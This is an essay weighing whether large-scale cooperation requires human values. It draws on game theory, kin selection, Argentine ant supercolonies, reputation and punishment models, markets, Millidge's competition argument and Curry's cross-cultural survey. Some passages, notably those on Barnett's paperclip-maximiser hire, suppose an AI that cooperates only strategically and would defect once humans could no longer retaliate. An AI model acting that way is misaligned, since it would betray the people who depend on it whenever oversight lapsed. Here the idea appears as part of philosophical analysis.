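# Does large-scale cooperation imply human values, and do human values imply cooperation?

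## The question, its two directions and the terms it uses

Moral philosophers, biologists and game theorists have long connected morality with cooperation. Human societies have rules against theft, lying and killing, and these rules let large numbers of people live and work together. If human morality is largely a means of living together, would any society that lives together well have something like it, whatever its members were made of and however they came about? And does holding human values make anyone cooperate?

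The connection between human morality and cooperation has solid support. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, describe morality as a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the problems of cooperation that recur in human social life, and they tested the theory in 60 societies. They use non-zero-sum games, in which one player's gain need not be another's loss, to identify these problems. ProSocial World's *Seven Moral Rules Found All Around the World* (2018) calls morality "a collection of tools for promoting cooperation". But a theory of what human morality is for does not settle what other cooperators would be like. Curry's *Morality as Cooperation* identifies morality with the solutions "employed by humans", and a problem may have solutions that no human has ever used.

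Two AI researchers have recently taken up the wider question. Beren Millidge gave a talk in San Diego in December 2025 about whether human values could survive among a great many competing AI systems. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge argues that competition leads to cooperation, which in turn leads to values like ours. In early 2026 Andrew Critch published *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, an essay on which moral verdicts members of very different civilisations would give if they were all trying to give the same answer.

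### Two claims

The first claim is that any society able to cooperate on a large scale must hold values like those of humans. The second is that whoever holds human values will cooperate because of them. Neither claim follows from the other. Every large society could need human values even if they fail to make most of the people who hold them cooperate, just as every airline pilot has passed a medical examination but passing one doesn't make someone a pilot. Human values could also reliably lead people to cooperate while being only one of several things that do.

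The two claims also face different counterexamples. A society with human values that tears itself apart counts against the claim that such values lead to cooperation, and any civil war supplies one. It does nothing to the claim that cooperation requires them. To refute that claim, someone would have to produce a society that cooperates on a vast scale without human values, and here observation mostly gives out, because every society known to run on contracts, laws and deliberate joint plans is a human one. (An ant colony is large and orderly, but it's doubtful that an ant could have done otherwise.)

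So the debate relies on imagined cases, most of all the paperclip maximiser, an agent whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. It would "tile the universe" with them, a phrase Joe Carlsmith uses in *Being nicer than Clippy*. Many such agents working together would form a paperclip civilisation, perfectly coordinated internally but indifferent to everything humans care about.

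### Cooperation and coordination

Cooperation means acting so that others gain, or so that there is a joint gain, when one could have acted otherwise. The definition deliberately leaves out motive, so a grocer who gives correct change because she fears for her reputation cooperates as fully as one who does so because she loves her neighbours. If the definition included goodwill, every cooperating society would automatically have goodwill, and the claim that cooperation requires human values would be partly true by definition.

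The standard model of why cooperation is hard is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who usually get the credit for discovering it, had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row in 1950. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect, that is, to go for their own advantage at the other's expense. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives these payoffs, with the row player's number first:

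| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The row player gets more by defecting in either case, so defecting strictly dominates cooperating. The same reasoning applies to the column player, so both defect and get 1 each, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated.

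Any payoffs in the same order also make a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection and S the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone. Here that is 5 > 3 > 1 > 0. These numbers also satisfy R ≥ ½(T + S), since 3 is more than 2.5, so two people who play repeatedly cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

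Ordinary exchange can have this structure too. In the encyclopedia's example, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would rather have two caps than one. Each is better off keeping their own cap whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had swapped.

The players in this game need not be selfish, because the payoffs can stand for anything they care about. The story usually told with the game features two bank robbers who care mostly about their own freedom, but two charities could face the same table. Suppose one works to cure malaria and the other to prevent blindness, and each charity's payoffs measure progress on its own cause. Each would defect to help its own patients, and both groups of patients would be worse off than if the charities had cooperated. Kindness removes the dilemma only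 if it changes how the players rank the four outcomes.

Coordination, by contrast, means matching one's choice to the choices of others, and it can fail even when nobody's interests conflict. Critch uses the familiar example of two people who have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow during the day but have not set a place or an hour. Both want to meet and neither minds where, so they rank the outcomes identically. This makes it a common-payoff game, in which neither is tempted to defect, but they may still go to different places and miss each other.

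Critch guesses that most readers will pick the Eiffel Tower at noon. This is a Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, which is an option people choose without communicating because each expects the others to find it obvious. He then varies the story. If one of the two has merely lost her phone, the other may have sent directions and be counting on her to follow them, so she doesn't know that they are both guessing. If the network is down across the whole city, and each knows that the other knows it, and so on, then both will look for the most guessable answer, and she can set off for the tower with more confidence. Critch argues that her confidence should rise again if there are also ten strangers, all trying to join the largest group, because a crowd's favourite is easier to predict than one person's choice.

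A long-time Parisian replied in the comments that they had first thought of the square in front of Notre-Dame. This is a small difficulty for anyone who hopes to find Schelling points among strangers from different worlds, because what seems obvious depends on what the guessers already share.

Cooperation is scalable if it holds up as the number, variety and distance of the participants grow. Number alone is a poor test, because a family firm that hires only cousins may run well and grow large while excluding everyone else, a pattern known as parochialism. A post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, says that if the goal is massive global cooperation, tight-knit and efficient groups could count as a form of organised crime, because they coordinate cheating inside a larger cooperative structure. That label is harsh for friends who do each other favours, but good cooperation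 at one scale can be defection at the next.

### Values, norms and agents

An agent is anything that has goals and chooses its actions to achieve them, and agency is the capacity to do so. People are agents. A firm or a state may be a group agent, if it makes sense to treat the collective itself as having beliefs and goals. An agent's values are the things it cares about.

It can value them intrinsically, for their own sake, or instrumentally, because they serve something else. A person may want a friend's company because she loves the friend, or because the friend owns a boat. The two kinds of caring can look the same for years, and habit makes them harder to tell apart. One commenter on Millidge's talk had used one kind of appointment calendar for five years without much thought, then switched after hearing of a better kind. Someone could deal fairly with her partners in the same unthinking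 way for decades, then stop once it no longer benefited her. The commenter considers only intrinsic caring to be real friendship and worth preserving into the distant future.

"Human values" is the hardest term in the debate to define. In the broad sense it covers everything humans care about for its own sake, including love, play, beauty, status and revenge. Cooperative norms are a much narrower set, the rules that sustain joint action, such as keeping promises, not stealing and returning favours. The Morality-as-Cooperation Lab's *About the Lab* describes morality in the narrower sense, as rules that help people get along, work together, keep the peace and promote the common good. Curry's project page at the London School of Economics, *Morality as Cooperation*, sorts these rules into family values, group loyalty, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property rights.

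The broad and narrow sets overlap, but many values belong to only one of them. People can honour a contract without appreciating music. The desires for revenge and status are also human, and they can wreck a joint project as easily as protect it. Even the list of seven reflects the traits of one species, since animals that leave their eggs after laying them would have little use for family values.

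The claim that cooperation requires human values therefore has a modest and an ambitious form. The modest form is that any large cooperating society will have rules against things like theft and broken promises. The ambitious form adds love, play, beauty and the rest of human values. Evidence for the modest form is not evidence for the ambitious one, and another commenter on Millidge's talk suspected that it used the first to support the second. The commenter could imagine a society of machines with working analogues of trust, reputation, affection and play, but saw no good reason to be confident that the affection would extend to humans, or even to machines that have experiences. Corporations also have reputations and make agreements, but a world containing only corporations would be lifeless.

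The modest form, however, can become a truism. If cooperative norms are whatever rules sustain joint action, then cooperating societies will obviously tend to have some. The claim is interesting only if someone specifies which rules they have and explains why other rules wouldn't work.

### What "implies" can mean

The strength of both claims also depends on what "implies" means. On the necessity reading, the link holds in every possible case, so one coherent counterexample refutes it, however far-fetched. On the tendency reading, selection or learning tends to produce the link. A far-fetched counterexample then proves very little, and testing the claim requires finding out how often the process leads somewhere else, and under what conditions. On the reason reading, any agent that wants the gains of cooperation has some reason to adopt human-like norms, and any agent with human values has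 some reason to cooperate. Bad behaviour does not refute this claim by itself, because an agent can ignore a reason or have other considerations that outweigh it.

Millidge counts anger among the mechanisms for punishing defectors. The claim that every large cooperating society has anger fails on the necessity reading, because we can coherently describe a society that detects and fines every cheat automatically and where nobody ever gets angry. The claim may well hold on the tendency reading. Among creatures that cannot read each other's thoughts, have no police and must decide on the spot whether to punish a cheat at a loss to themselves, those who get angry are less attractive targets for cheats, so selection could repeatedly produce something like anger.

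Millidge's argument is best read as a claim about what tends to happen. He lists conditions under which he expects cooperative values to evolve, and he concedes that agents with enough computing power might work out afresh each time whether to cooperate, and so build something recognisable as a civilisation without having values in the moral philosopher's sense. The paperclip civilisation most directly challenges the necessity reading. Using it against Millidge takes further argument, because an imagined society can be coherent and still be unlikely to arise.

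Critch also relies on tendencies when he reasons about which norms help civilisations survive and grow, but part of his argument fits the reason reading. He argues that most agents with goals can benefit from coordinating with others, and so have some reason to respect norms that potential partners would recognise. He does not infer that they will respect those norms. An agent can recognise a norm without endorsing it, or publicly endorse it without following it.

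## How cooperation grows to large numbers, and which motives each way requires

An agent that wants the gains of cooperation needs others to cooperate too, and an arrangement that works between two neighbours may fail among millions of strangers. Biologists and economists have proposed several mechanisms that could sustain cooperation, chiefly kinship, repeated dealings, reputation, punishment, institutions and markets. These mechanisms differ in how many participants they can support and in what those participants have to care about. If every mechanism that worked on a large scale depended on love or conscience, that would strongly support the claim that large-scale cooperation requires human values.

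### Kinship

An animal that helps others to its own detriment should leave fewer offspring than one that only accepts help, so it is puzzling that natural selection produced helpers. Hamilton showed in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964) that a gene can spread by making its bearer help relatives, because relatives often carry copies of the same gene. Relatedness, r, is the fraction of an individual's genes that a relative is expected to share through common ancestors. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads when rB > C, where B is the number of extra offspring the recipient has because of the help and C is the number the helper loses by giving it.

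The John Templeton Foundation's *The evolution of cooperation* works through a case in which an animal that helps its sibling has two fewer offspring, while the sibling has ten more. Siblings are related by one half, so the benefit counts as five, which is more than two, and the helping spreads. If the recipient were a first cousin, related by one eighth, the benefit would count as only 1.25, and the behaviour would die out. Hamilton expected that, in a world where genes strictly determined behaviour, nobody would die to save one person but everybody would die to save more than two brothers or eight first cousins.

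Nothing in the rule concerns motives. A honeybee that stings an intruder dies and protects its colony, and the rule covers it as well as it covers a devoted aunt. In humans the motive that evolved is love of family, which is certainly a human value, but it's a poor basis for a large society because r is close to zero between strangers. Powers and Lehmann (2016), in *When is bigger better?*, show that average relatedness in a group falls roughly in proportion to 1/N as the number of members, N, grows. Most insect colonies escape this by having very few members breed. If a single queen lays all the eggs, the workers are all siblings, however many there are. (The cells of an animal's body are closer still, since they all descend from one cell.)

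### Ants that cooperate with strangers

Some ant societies are far too large and mixed for kinship to explain them. People accidentally carried the Argentine ant from South America to Europe. In *Evolution of supercolonies*, Giraud, Pedersen and Keller (2002) collected workers from 33 places along about 6,000 kilometres of European coast. They put pairs of workers from different places in a small vial for ten minutes and scored each encounter from 0 (the ants ignored each other) to 5 (a prolonged fight).

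The ants belonged to two supercolonies. Workers from the same supercolony never attacked each other, even when their nests were thousands of kilometres apart. Encounters between workers from different supercolonies ended in a death in 235 of 241 trials. The larger supercolony ran from Italy to the Atlantic coast of Spain, with millions of nests and billions of workers, and Giraud and colleagues described it as the largest cooperative unit on record. Its ants mix freely between nests, so relatedness between nestmates is effectively zero, and workers spend their lives raising unrelated young.

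Argentine ants recognise their own colony by inherited cues. The proposed explanation is that, in the crowded nesting grounds of a newly invaded country, colonies with the most common cues fought less with their neighbours and grew faster, until the rarer cues disappeared. If so, the ants are peaceful because they can't tell strangers from nestmates, which requires no goodwill.

This cooperation may not last, because a worker that raises unrelated young gains nothing under Hamilton's rule. A mutant that made larvae grow into queens instead of workers should therefore spread, and Giraud and colleagues suggest that the system may be "doomed to failure". *Native supercolonies of unrelated individuals in the invasive Argentine ant* (Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues, 2006) reports that supercolonies in South America are only 25 to 500 metres across. Supercolonies of that size can compete with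 each other, so one full of selfish mutants can lose to a healthier one, but a supercolony that covers most of a coastline has hardly any neighbours to compete with.

A more basic objection to the ant example is that ants aren't agents who could have acted otherwise. Biologists use the word "cooperation" more loosely, for behaviour that benefits another individual and that selection favoured for that reason, which requires neither choice nor motive. The John Templeton Foundation contrasts the apparent purposes of a bacterium, which natural selection produces, with the actual purposes of a person who picks something up because she wants it. An ant seems nearer to the bacterium. Giraud and colleagues kept colonies from both supercolonies in the same laboratory conditions for 18 months, long enough for every original worker to have died, and workers from the two supercolonies still killed each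 other when they met, whereas two human armies in that position might have tried a truce.

I think this objection mostly succeeds, in that the ants do not refute the claim that a large society *of agents* needs human values. But they do show that it is wrong to infer that the members of a society are decent because it is large and internally peaceful, a cruder inference that is easy to make without noticing.

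### Repeated dealings

Agents who can choose are able to respond to what others did last time. In a single prisoner's dilemma both players defect, but suppose that after every round they meet again with probability d. Suppose also that each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. With the payoffs given earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting alone, 1 each for mutual defection), a player who keeps cooperating can expect 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1−d). A player who defects now gets 5 at once and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + d/(1−d). Cooperating is at least as good when

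3/(1−d) ≥ 5 + d/(1−d).

Multiplying both sides by (1−d) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least 1/2. If the chance of meeting again is 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. If the chance is 0.25, cooperation is worth 4 and defection about 5.3, so cooperation breaks down.

None of this requires the players to care about each other. Axelrod (2000) calls the effect "the shadow of the future" and says that it supports cooperation "even among egoists". The threshold depends on how the players retaliate. Tit for tat, Axelrod's example, cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. It is more forgiving, so it needs a higher d. A player who defects once against it and then cooperates again gets 5 and then 0, instead of the 3 and 3 from steady cooperation. With these payoffs, the defection is unprofitable only if d is at least 2/3.

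If both players knew which round was the last, neither would have a reason to cooperate in it, so neither would have anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round. Even with a long and uncertain future, cooperation is only one possible outcome. Two players who each expect the other to defect every time will both do so, because cooperating alone earns 0. The threshold of 1/2 therefore shows when selfish players *can* sustain cooperation, but it doesn't show that they will.

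### Why reciprocity weakens in larger groups

The standard model for more than two players is the public goods game. Each player has 10 coins and may put them into a common fund. The fund triples, and the players split it equally, whether or not they contributed. If nobody contributes, everyone ends with 10 coins.

| Players | A contributor's own return on each coin | Each player's coins if all contribute | Coins of a lone free-rider |
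|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 30 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 30 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 30 | 37 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 30 | 39.7 |

A selfish person contributes when there are two players, but with four or more she does better by keeping her coins, even though everyone would be three times richer if all contributed. Powers and Lehmann point out that in games of this kind a contributor's own return shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of players, but that many real public goods are less simple. A second lookout adds less than the first, while bark beetles gain nothing from attacking a conifer until there are enough of them to overwhelm its resin. When a good requires a minimum number of contributors, the incentive to help can rise with group size before it falls.

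A player who cared about each of the others a third as much as about herself would contribute in a group of any size, because every coin she gives returns three to the group. Players without such concern can rely on reciprocity instead, but it becomes harder to target as the group grows. Between two people, refusing to cooperate hurts the person who cheated, but in a group of a hundred, someone who stops contributing because of one cheat also hurts the 98 others who did nothing wrong.

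In 1988, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed this problem for players who contribute if at least a set number of the others contributed in the previous round. As Powers and Lehmann explain, when groups form at random, the only stable rule is the strictest one, under which a player contributes only if everyone else did. Under a laxer rule, players can keep contributing despite a free-rider, who then does better than they do.

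The strict rule, however, is very hard to establish, because it benefits its followers only in a group where everyone follows it. If one person in ten follows it, a random group of four will consist entirely of followers one time in 10,000, and a random group of ten one time in ten billion. The rule is also fragile. If each member accidentally fails to contribute one time in a hundred, a group of four will complete a round without a lapse 96% of the time, but a group of a hundred only 37% of the time. Henrich and Boyd (2001) conclude that selection is unlikely to favour this kind of cooperation in groups larger than about ten, unless the members are very closely related.

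That number depends on the model. Takezawa, in *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, calls Boyd and Richerson's conclusion "premature", because the results change significantly if players raise or lower their contributions according to the others' average instead of stopping altogether. *Hunter-Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation* (2014) uses a more realistic model, with small groups inside larger populations, and finds that earlier work had underestimated how readily such cooperation can evolve. But cooperation evolves in this model only if the groups are small and relatedness is at the high end of the estimates for real hunter-gatherers. So ten isn't a hard limit, but I doubt that reciprocity alone can sustain cooperation among as many people as live in a city.

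### Reputation

If people know who cheated, they can refuse to help that person, even if they have never met, and go on helping everyone else. Powers and Lehmann describe a simple model in which some players help only those who helped someone else last time, while others never help. The helpers can avoid being replaced by the cheats only if the probability of knowing a partner's record is greater than the cost of helping divided by its benefit. If helping has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4, people must know the record of more than a quarter of the partners they meet.

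This is harder in large groups than in small ones. In simulations that Powers and Lehmann cite, where ten randomly chosen people could observe each interaction, helping was stable in groups of 20 but very rare in groups of 100. Memory is also a limit. When people in an experiment had to recall whether each of 15 group members had cooperated last time, they were wrong 24% of the time, about as often as if they had remembered half and guessed the rest. Gossip can fill some of the gaps, but it picks up errors as it spreads, and some people who pass it on lie.

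Cooperation is possible without reputations, at least in theory. Duffy and Xie (2016) report a result by the economist Michihiro Kandori, who showed that anonymous strangers paired at random can sustain a norm of cooperation under certain conditions. Anyone who has been cheated starts cheating in turn, so a single defection spreads until it hurts the person who began it. The drawback is that one mistake could set off the same spread.

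Like the grocer who fears for her good name, a person who helps others for the sake of her reputation need not care about them. But unlike a person with a conscience, she has a reason to cheat whenever she is sure nobody will find out.

### Punishment and institutions

Punishment can also target only the cheat, and the penalty needed hardly depends on the size of the group. In the public goods game with a hundred players, a free-rider gains 9.7 coins by contributing nothing, so a fine of 10 coins makes cheating unprofitable. The same fine would be enough with a million players.

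It is hard to get people to impose punishment, because someone who contributes but leaves the punishing to others spends nothing on it and still benefits from the order it creates. Game theorists call this second-order free-riding. A limited budget for punishment also has to be divided among all the cheats. If the hundred players have 30 coins' worth of fines to hand out, three free-riders would lose 10 each and regret it, but sixty would lose half a coin each and carry on. Powers and Lehmann criticise several models of punishment for leaving out this division and letting every cheat suffer the full fine, as if the whole fund were spent on each one. When the division is included, punishment takes few resources to maintain where nearly everyone already cooperates and is very hard to introduce where few do.

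Moral motives matter here because a purely selfish agent has no reason to sacrifice anything to punish a stranger it will never meet again. People apparently do so anyway. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) notes that both laboratory and field data suggest this, even in one-time encounters. *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* (Bowles and Gintis) makes a predisposition to punish norm violators, even at a personal loss, central to its account of human cooperation. Indignation would supply that motive, but so would a taste for revenge, so punishers need not be kind.

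Institutions can make the motive less necessary by changing who gains from enforcement. In three Japanese villages with common land (Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka), the villagers hired monitors to stop households from taking too much timber. The monitors did their job instead of shirking because they could demand money and saké from any rule-breaker they caught. In the irrigation systems of the Spanish *huertas*, a monitor kept a third of each fine. In both cases, which Powers and Lehmann take from the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, greed was enough to motivate the monitors.

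Institutions can also make reputation work among strangers. Under the Law Merchant, a system for traders in medieval Europe, judges settled disputes and kept a record of who had behaved badly, so a merchant could learn about a stranger without depending on gossip. Groups can also expel cheats. But if a group benefits from its size, expelling a member hurts those who remain, so the threat may not be credible. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) shows that expulsion can still sustain cooperation, even when the players know how many rounds there will be.

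Punishment is hard to introduce in a large group, but Powers and Lehmann argue that institutions begin in small ones, where a modest effort is enough to deter the few possible cheats. A small group that builds and maintains an irrigation canal grows more food, so its population grows, and by the time the group is large almost everyone in it already cooperates. They prefer this explanation to the theory that cooperation spreads because people copy the majority, since copying the majority preserves helping where it is common but eliminates it where it is rare.

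Their account does ask something of the founders, who must be able to communicate, look ahead and form shared goals. That rules out ants. It doesn't rule out much else, because the shared goal can be as narrow as a working canal, and each founder may want the canal for a different reason. (Agents who share their final goals as well, like the members of the paperclip civilisation, might need far less policing.)

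### Markets

Markets extend cooperation to people who share no project. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that this distinguishes markets from tribes and teams, whose members pursue common ends. People in a market need to agree only on means, namely a price and rules about property and contracts. His best-known example is tin. If a mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, its price rises and manufacturers all over the world use less of it. Hardly any of them know why tin has become scarce, and none of them needs to approve of what the freed tin is used for. People with opposed aims, such as a pacifist and an arms dealer, can therefore make each other richer without knowing of each other.

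Market exchange scales further than any of the mechanisms so far, but it relies on some of them. Whenever one side delivers before the other pays, the other can cheat, so without courts, reputations or at least regular customers, people could trade only what they can swap on the spot. Markets also do little for the villagers in the public goods game. The fund benefits everyone equally, whether or not they contribute, so nobody has a reason to buy a share.

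Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, applies Hayek's point to an extreme case in which a human hires a paperclip maximiser and pays it a wage. The machine does the job well and spends its earnings on paperclips, and both sides are better off. Barnett uses the case to show that an AI system might do what a person wants either because it shares the person's values or because it gets something in return. He thinks the second is much easier to arrange. He argues that a system that can earn money lawfully has little to gain from risking theft or violence, and that many agents would want to protect a legal order that lets them make long-term plans.

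The example is convincing about the exchange itself, but its assumption that the machine has to exchange anything is weak. Barnett recognises that AI pessimists tend to reject this assumption because they expect a far more intelligent system to need humans about as much as humans need ants. He disagrees because he expects such systems to live under laws and among other agents strong enough to matter. In the repeated game, the threshold of 1/2 depended on the victim being able to retaliate, which left a defector with 5 once and then 1 in every later round. If the victim can't retaliate and the defector can keep taking 5, defection is worth 5/(1−d), which is more than the 3/(1−d) from cooperating at any value of d, so the prospect of meeting again would not keep a selfish player honest.

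Several mechanisms scale to large groups, but only some of them rely on moral motives. Love of family weakens as relatives become more distant, and indignation is most useful where nobody is paid to enforce the rules. Courts, paid monitors and prices can organise millions of agents who care only about coins or paperclips, provided that no agent is strong enough to ignore them. This is good evidence for the modest claim that large societies of agents need some rules against theft and broken promises. It does not support the ambitious claim that they also need love, play and beauty. Support for that claim would have to come from an argument about how cooperators evolve.

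## The argument that competition and cooperation produce human-like values

Paid monitors can keep a village honest, but people also feel affection, indignation and shame. A theory of how cooperators evolve might explain why. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Millidge, 2026) offers one, in response to a worry from the blogger Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch". AI systems can copy themselves quickly, so a world with trillions of them might have so many competitors for every resource that each could barely survive. Any system that spent effort on something other than gaining resources and copying itself would lose to one that didn't, and eventually nothing of value would be left.

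Millidge's reply is that human values came out of exactly this kind of competition. Our ancestors lived under it, like every other species, and it produced creatures that care about a great deal besides reproducing. He also points to plankton, which compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean and yet have never narrowed to a single best plankton. When one type becomes common, others that exploit its weaknesses do better and its advantage shrinks, an effect biologists call frequency-dependent selection. This shows that competition can preserve variety, but variety isn't value, and he grants that plankton presumably have no values at all. To get from competition to values like ours, the argument needs five premises:

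1. Competition rewards groups whose members cooperate.
2. Cooperation lasts only if something deters defection.
3. Agents with limited computing power cannot work out afresh each time whether cheating would pay, so they store the answers as drives and norms.
4. These stored drives and norms are what we call human values.
5. Other cooperating societies face the same problems, so they would store similar drives and norms.

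In Millidge's version, each drive helps sustain cooperation. Friendship makes people help each other out of trouble, anger makes them punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who is becoming too powerful to need the rules. Culture then builds on these drives, as each generation teaches its rules to the next and refines them into abstractions such as duty, justice and eventually Kantian ethics. He counts liberalism as a cultural invention of this sort, because it lets people who disagree about almost everything work together, and he notes that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the 18th and 19th centuries.

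### The conditions

Millidge expects cooperative values to evolve only under certain conditions. He lists six, and for most of them he describes what would happen if the condition were missing.

| Condition | Expected result if it fails |
|---|---|
| Agents have roughly equal power | The strongest has less reason to cooperate, and one that is stronger than all the others together can dictate |
| Both sides can gain from dealing with each other | Cooperation is no longer worthwhile |
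| Agents are able to defect and deceive | Cooperation continues, but many human values disappear |
| Agents remember each other and have reputations | Agents who will never meet again should always defect |
| Agents can communicate well | Large-scale cooperation becomes hard |
| Agents have limited computing power | Cooperation continues, but agents calculate when to defect instead of having values |

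Whether agents can gain from cooperating depends partly on what they want. He expects an AI that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about staplers to have much less to trade than two humans, who want many things at different times. A commenter replied that even the two AIs could gain by pooling their resources under a compromise that gives the weaker one's goal a small share.

If agents lost their memories or their means of communication, cooperation and cooperative values would decline together, as one would expect if cooperation produces those values. But if cheating became impossible, or calculation took little effort, cooperation would continue without the values. So Millidge himself describes large cooperating societies that lack human values.

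### Competition between groups and inside them

He sums up his first premise as "competition creates cooperation", which is true of only some kinds of competition. In the public goods game described earlier, each player has 10 coins, and whatever the players contribute is tripled and shared equally. Suppose two groups of ten play it, one with eight contributors and two free-riders, the other with two contributors and eight free-riders.

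| | Each contributor's coins | Each free-rider's coins |
|---|---|---|
| Group with eight contributors | 24 | 34 |
| Group with two contributors | 6 | 16 |
| Average across both groups | 20.4 | 19.6 |

Free-riders end up with more coins than contributors in each group, but contributors have more on average because most of them are in the richer group. If people left descendants or imitators in proportion to their coins, contributors would rise from 50% to 51% of the whole population.

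Contributors would lose this advantage if they were spread evenly between the groups. With five in each, every contributor would have 15 coins and every free-rider 25. Even in the original case, the contributors' share of the better group falls from 80% to about 74% in one generation, so free-riders will eventually take over both groups unless people regroup or successful groups replace failed ones. Competition therefore favours cooperation when cooperators tend to be together and whole groups succeed or fail, but it favours free-riders when individuals compete inside a group.

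Firms compete as groups, so they offer a test of this argument. *The origins of human prosociality* (Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele, 2018) found that people trusted others more if they worked in firms facing more competition. Trust also rose when competition increased in the American state where people lived, when people moved to more competitive industries, and when groups in a laboratory experiment faced more competition. The first finding could reflect more trusting people choosing to join competitive industries. The laboratory result is much harder to explain that way, because the experimenters decided how much competition each group faced.

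This is good evidence that competition between groups can strengthen trust, at least in humans. It doesn't show that competition would create trust in agents that had none, because everyone in the study already had a human capacity for it. A firm whose employees trust each other may also use that advantage to do harm. Millidge acknowledges the common complaint that competition for profit leads companies to pollute and underpay, and a company can do both while its managers cooperate well with each other.

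### Why agents would store rules

Members of a cooperating group can gain by cheating, so it is hard to dispute that the group needs some deterrent if its members have different interests and are able to cheat. But deterrence can take many forms. Japanese villagers, for example, deterred timber thieves with monitors who wanted saké. Millidge argues that deterrence leads to values because thinking takes effort. He describes values as a "distilled heuristic of the game theory underlying cooperation". People who steal or kill usually suffer for it because others retaliate, and a rule like "thou shalt not steal" means they don't have to work this out every time.

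Such a rule can work better than case-by-case judgement. Suppose someone has a hundred chances to steal, and five of the thefts would go undetected. She gains 1 from an undetected theft and loses 20 from a detected one. If she steals whenever she judges it safe, and her judgements are 90% accurate, she will on average take 4.5 of the safe chances and 9.5 of the unsafe ones. She then gains 4.5 and loses 190, for a net loss of 185.5, so she would do far better by never stealing and staying at 0.

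The rule remains the better policy until her accuracy reaches about 99.7%. At 99.9%, stealing selectively leaves her about 3 ahead. She would still pass up roughly 95 of the hundred chances, so she would look honest to most observers. Limited computing power is one of Millidge's conditions because the rule protects poor judges of risk from their own mistakes but only hinders an extremely good one.

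### Friendship and useful habits

The commenter who switched appointment calendars objects that Millidge conflates two ways of storing what works: the drives that evolution builds in and the habits that individuals learn because the habits benefit them. Machine-learning researchers use the term "amortised inference" for doing a calculation in advance and reusing the result, and the commenter would apply it only to the habits.

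Dropping such habits is easy and takes no great intelligence. Someone who has walked the same way for decades will change her gait as soon as she puts on high heels. Limited computing power therefore gives less protection than Millidge's argument requires, because an agent that cannot always calculate the best moment to cheat may still notice that a habit of honesty no longer benefits it.

The commenter's view that such a habit is not real friendship has wide support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost every philosophical account of friendship requires each friend to care about the other for the other's sake.

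The thread also contains the objection that friendship comes first and leads to cooperation, whereas Millidge argues that competition leads to cooperation, which then leads to friendship. They can both be right if they describe different timescales. Over many generations, animals that become attached to their partners may cooperate better and leave more young, and within one animal's life, the attachment makes it cooperate. But this supports Millidge's argument only where something like evolution shapes the agents' drives. Agents that start with other goals and discover that friendliness is useful would learn to act friendly without becoming attached to their partners.

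One possible defence is that competition would reward intrinsic caring directly if agents could tell who cares. A partner who cares about you is safer than one who is always looking for a better offer, so agents who care would attract more and better partners. Humans cannot inspect each other's intentions, but blushing, loyalty in bad times and years of shared history give some evidence of caring. The defence is weaker for the AI systems Millidge has in mind, because he thinks they may be able to read each other's source code. An agent that could verify that a partner would keep a purely strategic promise would not need the partner to care about it.

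### Are the stored norms what we call human values?

The fourth premise needs evidence about actual human values, and much of the best comes from Curry and colleagues. They surveyed 60 societies from six regions, using the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of material, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year. Their searches found 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms, from sources published over about 300 years. Two of the researchers read every paragraph for evidence that people considered any of seven cooperative behaviours good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then checked the 1,426 paragraphs that looked relevant.

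They finished with 962 moral judgements, and 961 were favourable.

| Behaviour | Favourable paragraphs | Societies, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 214 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 43 |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 |
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 |

The exception was a paragraph about the Chuuk of the Pacific, among whom open theft could earn admiration as a show of dominance. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk described respect for property as good.

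Fairness appeared in only nine societies, but the other 51 don't necessarily reject it. Curry and colleagues counted only cases where people divided something to settle or avoid a dispute, not praise for sharing in general. This distinction was hard to apply. Before the three readers met to settle their differences, the third reader's agreement with the other two on fairness was only 0.14, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Societies with thinner records also yielded fewer of the seven values, which suggests that ethnographers often didn't record what people approved of.

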